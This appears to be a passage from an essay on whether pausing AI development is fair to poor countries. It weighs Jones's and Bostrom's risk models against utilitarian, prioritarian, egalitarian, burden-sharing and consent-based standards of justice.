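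Jones's example shows how far apart the choices of rich and poor could be. AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of extinction, and people should keep using it as long as *v* is below the growth rate divided by the risk. If the risk is 1% a year, that ratio is 10. The average American would continue for 40 years, until consumption had risen 55-fold, and would face a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If the risk is 2%, the ratio is 5. The American would stop at once, but a poorer person with a *v* of 3 would continue for 20 years, until consumption had risen sevenfold. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

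The results also depend on the shape of the curve. If extra consumption loses its value faster, people become much more careful. On one standard alternative, an American facing a 1% yearly risk would stop after 4.5 years instead of 40. But that curve isn't useful for comparing countries. Its formula, *v* = 7*c* − 1, is negative for anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, which implies that most people in poor countries would be better off dead.

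### Smaller and later gains

The sums above measure what people would accept, not what their lives are worth. A poor person takes a dangerous job because they need the money, and their death is as great a loss as anyone else's. A government that compared deaths by willingness to pay would count one year of an American's life as equal to about 40 years of the poorer person's. None of the standards of fairness discussed below would allow that.

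The calculations also assume that both people gain the same 10%. If the poorer person gained less than about 5%, they would accept less risk than the American. If AI adds about twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones, as the estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* implies, the two would accept roughly the same risk.

Poor people would accept even less risk if the gains from AI reached them later. If the poorer person's 10% gain arrived ten years after the American's, and they discounted the future at 4% a year, the most risk they would accept would fall from 3.1% to 2.1%. If the gain were also only 5%, that maximum would fall to 1.1%, below the American's 1.6%. Poor countries could therefore have good reason to want a longer pause than rich ones, even though their people need the money more.

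Medicine changes the calculation because it offers years of life in return for a risk to life. Jones finds that people on the more cautious curve would accept a 4.9% risk of extinction for 10% growth, and a 29% risk if AI also halved the death rate. Income matters much less when the benefit is longer life. Someone with 40 years left who would gain two more from better medicine should accept a risk of up to 4.8%, whether they live in Boston or Lilongwe. But if the medicine reached Lilongwe so late that it added only one year, the limit there would be 2.4%.

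### Should the worse off want superintelligence sooner?

Bostrom studies the timing by counting years of life rather than money. In his model, safety research gradually lowers the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, but people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. Let *p*₀ be the risk today, *r* the rate at which it falls, *m*₀ the yearly death rate now and *m*₁ the much lower rate after a successful launch. The best wait in years is

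*t* = ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)] / *r*

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. People with 40 years left on average should wait 9.4 years, and people with 35 years left should wait 8.3.

Many governments give extra weight to the worst off when they compare policies. Bostrom argues that doing so would make the best launch date for superintelligence earlier, because he thinks the poor and the sick should want it sooner. He considers one view that favors a later launch, which is that a life is more or less complete at 70, so the young have the most to lose from an early launch. He rejects this view because superintelligence might make old people healthy again.

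His claim that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average is doubtful. About half of Uganda's people are under 17, and a 17-year-old there can expect to live over 50 more years. About half of Germany's people are over 45, and a 45-year-old there can expect fewer than 40. For people with 50 years left, the formula gives a wait of 11.2 years. Ugandans might therefore prefer to wait longer than Germans, unless their poverty outweighed the extra years.

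Bostrom also sets aside which countries would gain most, though he notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others. A commenter on his paper fears that powerful people would make superintelligence serve only themselves and then dominate everyone else forever. If that is likely, the poor have more to lose than the paper assumes. Bostrom told other critics that he would not defend counting only people alive today as a complete moral view.

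### The greatest total, or priority to the worst off?

Two invented cases show how different moral standards can lead to different conclusions from the same facts. The numbers measure how well off each person is, and a one-point gain is the same benefit no matter who receives it.

| Case | Each rich person | Each poor person |
|---|---|---|
| No pause, and AI helps everyone | 110 | 52 |
| No pause, and AI harms the poor | 110 | 45 |
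| Pause, in either case | 100 | 50 |

Utilitarians want the greatest total welfare. Poor countries have roughly 4 billion people and high-income countries about 1.4 billion. If AI would harm the poor, a pause would leave each poor person 5 points better off and each rich person 10 points worse off. The poor would gain 20 billion points in total and the rich would lose 14 billion, so utilitarians would support the pause. If the two groups were the same size, utilitarians would reject it whether or not AI would harm the poor, because each rich person would lose more than each poor person gained.

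In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a different standard, the Priority View, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. With groups of equal size, someone who holds this view would support the pause in the second case if a point for the poor counted more than twice as much as a point for the rich. Parfit gives no formula for the weights and says people must use their judgement.

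John Rawls went further in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His difference principle allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off members of society. Applied to the whole world, it would reject the pause in the first case, because 52 is better than 50, and require it in the second. But Rawls did not apply it globally. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that rich countries have a duty to help very poor ones only until they can run decent institutions of their own. Other philosophers, such as Charles Beitz, have defended a global version of the principle.

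Giving priority to the worst off doesn't mean siding with whoever in a poor country would lose most from a pause. A programmer in Nairobi would lose more from a one-year halt than a farmer in rural Malawi without electricity, but the farmer is worse off, and an epidemic that overwhelmed the nearest hospital could kill her. For people like her, the strongest argument against a pause is probably that it could delay medicines or reduce the government's budget.

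### Equality, and the case against levelling down

People who value equality for its own sake think it is bad for some people to be worse off than others, wherever they live. By that standard, the pause is better in one respect even when it leaves both rich and poor worse off than they would have been with AI, because it narrows the gap between them from 58 points to 50.

Parfit's Levelling Down Objection is that if inequality is bad in itself, it would be in one way better to blind everyone who can see, even though this would help no blind person. Many people find that impossible to believe. Parfit's alternative avoids the problem because it is about how badly off people are, not how they compare with others. He compares the poor to people at high altitude, who struggle to breathe because the air is thin and would struggle just as much if nobody lived lower down.

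A real pause could level down in this way. In Latham-Proença's growth model, a one-year delay narrows the gap for the first ten years, but only because rich countries lose income. Nobody in Mali gains, and Mali's own losses come later.

The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that levelling down is better in one way. In a passage quoted by Mises Wire, he says he would not blind everyone for the sake of equality, because "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he adds that the Priority View can't explain why some well-off people feel ashamed of living so much better than others, because on that view they can regret that the poor live badly but have no reason to regret that they themselves live well.

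Even if Temkin is right, equality alone is a weak reason to make poor countries wait for medicine. A better reason to care about the gap is that it gives some countries power over others. If a pause kept a rich country from gaining the military or commercial power to dictate terms to Mali, Mali would be better off and the objection would not apply. This argument supports limits on AI research that speeds itself up, which is the most likely source of a lasting lead, more than a general halt.

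Some egalitarians care about equality only among people who share a government or work together. For them, the gap between Britain and Mali may not be unjust. Parfit points out that they could favour less global redistribution than a utilitarian would, since the largest inequalities are between countries.

### Who should pay for safety?

Climate change raised a similar problem in the 1990s, when rich countries wanted poor ones to avoid the dirty industries that had made the rich countries rich. Henry Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality*, proposed three principles for dividing the costs:

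1. Those who gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent should bear extra burdens, at least large enough to cancel the advantage.
2. Those with the most resources should normally contribute the most to a shared effort.
3. The poorest should be guaranteed a minimum.

The first principle applies to AI if American and Chinese developers expose everyone to danger while their own countries collect most of the profits. They should then end the danger and also pay for the safety research and for the losses that a pause causes elsewhere. The case is less clear than it was for climate change, because rich countries had already damaged the atmosphere when Shue wrote, whereas most of the harm people fear from AI hasn't happened.

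Developers might answer that poor countries benefit from AI too. Shue responded to the same argument about industrial technology by arguing that poor countries had mostly paid for what they received, often by going into debt. His response applies to the AI advice that Penda's clinics buy in Nairobi, but less to free chatbots and open-weight models. A fair calculation would subtract the value of these free tools from what developers owe.

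Developers might also say that they never intended any harm. Shue answers that intention matters for punishment but not for responsibility. Someone who accidentally breaks a neighbour's window should still pay to replace it, but shouldn't face a fine as well.

Shue's second principle counts against a pause without compensation. In the growth model, a pause takes the same percentage of everyone's income in the long run, so it works like a flat tax. In his example of why flat rates can be unfair, three people with incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900 must each give up a third. The first two can manage, but the third is left with $600 in a place where survival costs $750. A pause that cost 1% of income would take $400 from someone with $40,000 and $10 from someone with $1,000, who may have nothing to spare.

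These principles determine how to divide the cost of a pause, but not whether there should be one. They would also require the leading states to help poor countries prepare for accidents and attacks if AI development continued at full speed.

### A fair say

A decision can also be unfair because the people it affects had no part in it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, whereas Häggström complains that AI companies have asked almost nobody. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would stop all large projects, and calls instead for democratic consent from well-informed voters.

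Häggström likewise criticizes Bostrom's paper on timing for not discussing consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's people to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. About half the world's people live in poor countries, so rich countries could not supply that majority alone. The result might disappoint him, because voters in poor countries who expected large gains could reasonably vote to build it.

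The demand for consent also applies to a pause. If the United States and China halted AI without consulting India, Indian patients could object that others had decided how long they must wait for new drugs. Häggström's side can reply that extinction, unlike a pause, is permanent. That is a good reason to require broader consent for building superintelligence than for a short pause. But the deaths of patients during a pause are permanent too, so the reply gets weaker as the pause gets longer.

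Bostrom describes how a short pause might never end. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to wait a few more decades, each group of leaders can postpone the launch and leave the next group to do the same. A pause run only by rich countries could be extended repeatedly in this way even if everyone involved meant well. This is another reason to give poor countries a vote on each extension.

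### Which standards favour a pause?

| Standard | Favours a pause if | Opposes a pause if |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest total welfare | The harm it prevents outweighs the income and medicine it delays | It adds little safety, or sets off a financial crisis |
| Priority to the worst off | The poorest are the most exposed to AI disasters and would get its benefits late anyway | AI would soon bring them medicine or income |
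| Equality between countries | A race would give the leaders a lasting advantage | The pause itself would make their lead permanent |
| Duty of those who create the risk | The leading AI states pay for what poor countries lose | Poor countries must bear their own losses |
| A fair say | Most people, including most in poor countries, accept it | A few powerful states impose it |

The first two rows depend heavily on how much danger a delay removes. Gan compares the later risk removed by an extra month of safety research with the risk from existing AI during that month. Suppose the remaining risk of a fatal disaster is 10%, a month's research removes a fiftieth of it, and existing AI poses a 0.05% risk during that month. The delay then cuts the total risk by 0.15 percentage points.

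By Jones's reasoning, the average American would permanently give up 0.9% of their income in return for that, and the person with a twentieth of the income would give up 0.45%. In the World Bank's transformative scenario, a month's delay costs about 0.16%, so both would accept it. Under full automation, the delay eventually costs 1.3%, and both would refuse unless they heavily discounted a loss so far in the future. If AI takes over half of the tasks people do today, the delay costs 0.47%. The American would accept that, and the poorer person would narrowly refuse if the loss reached both at the same time. But it would reach the poorer person about ten years later, and a discount rate of 4% a year reduces it to the equivalent of 0.32%, which they would accept.
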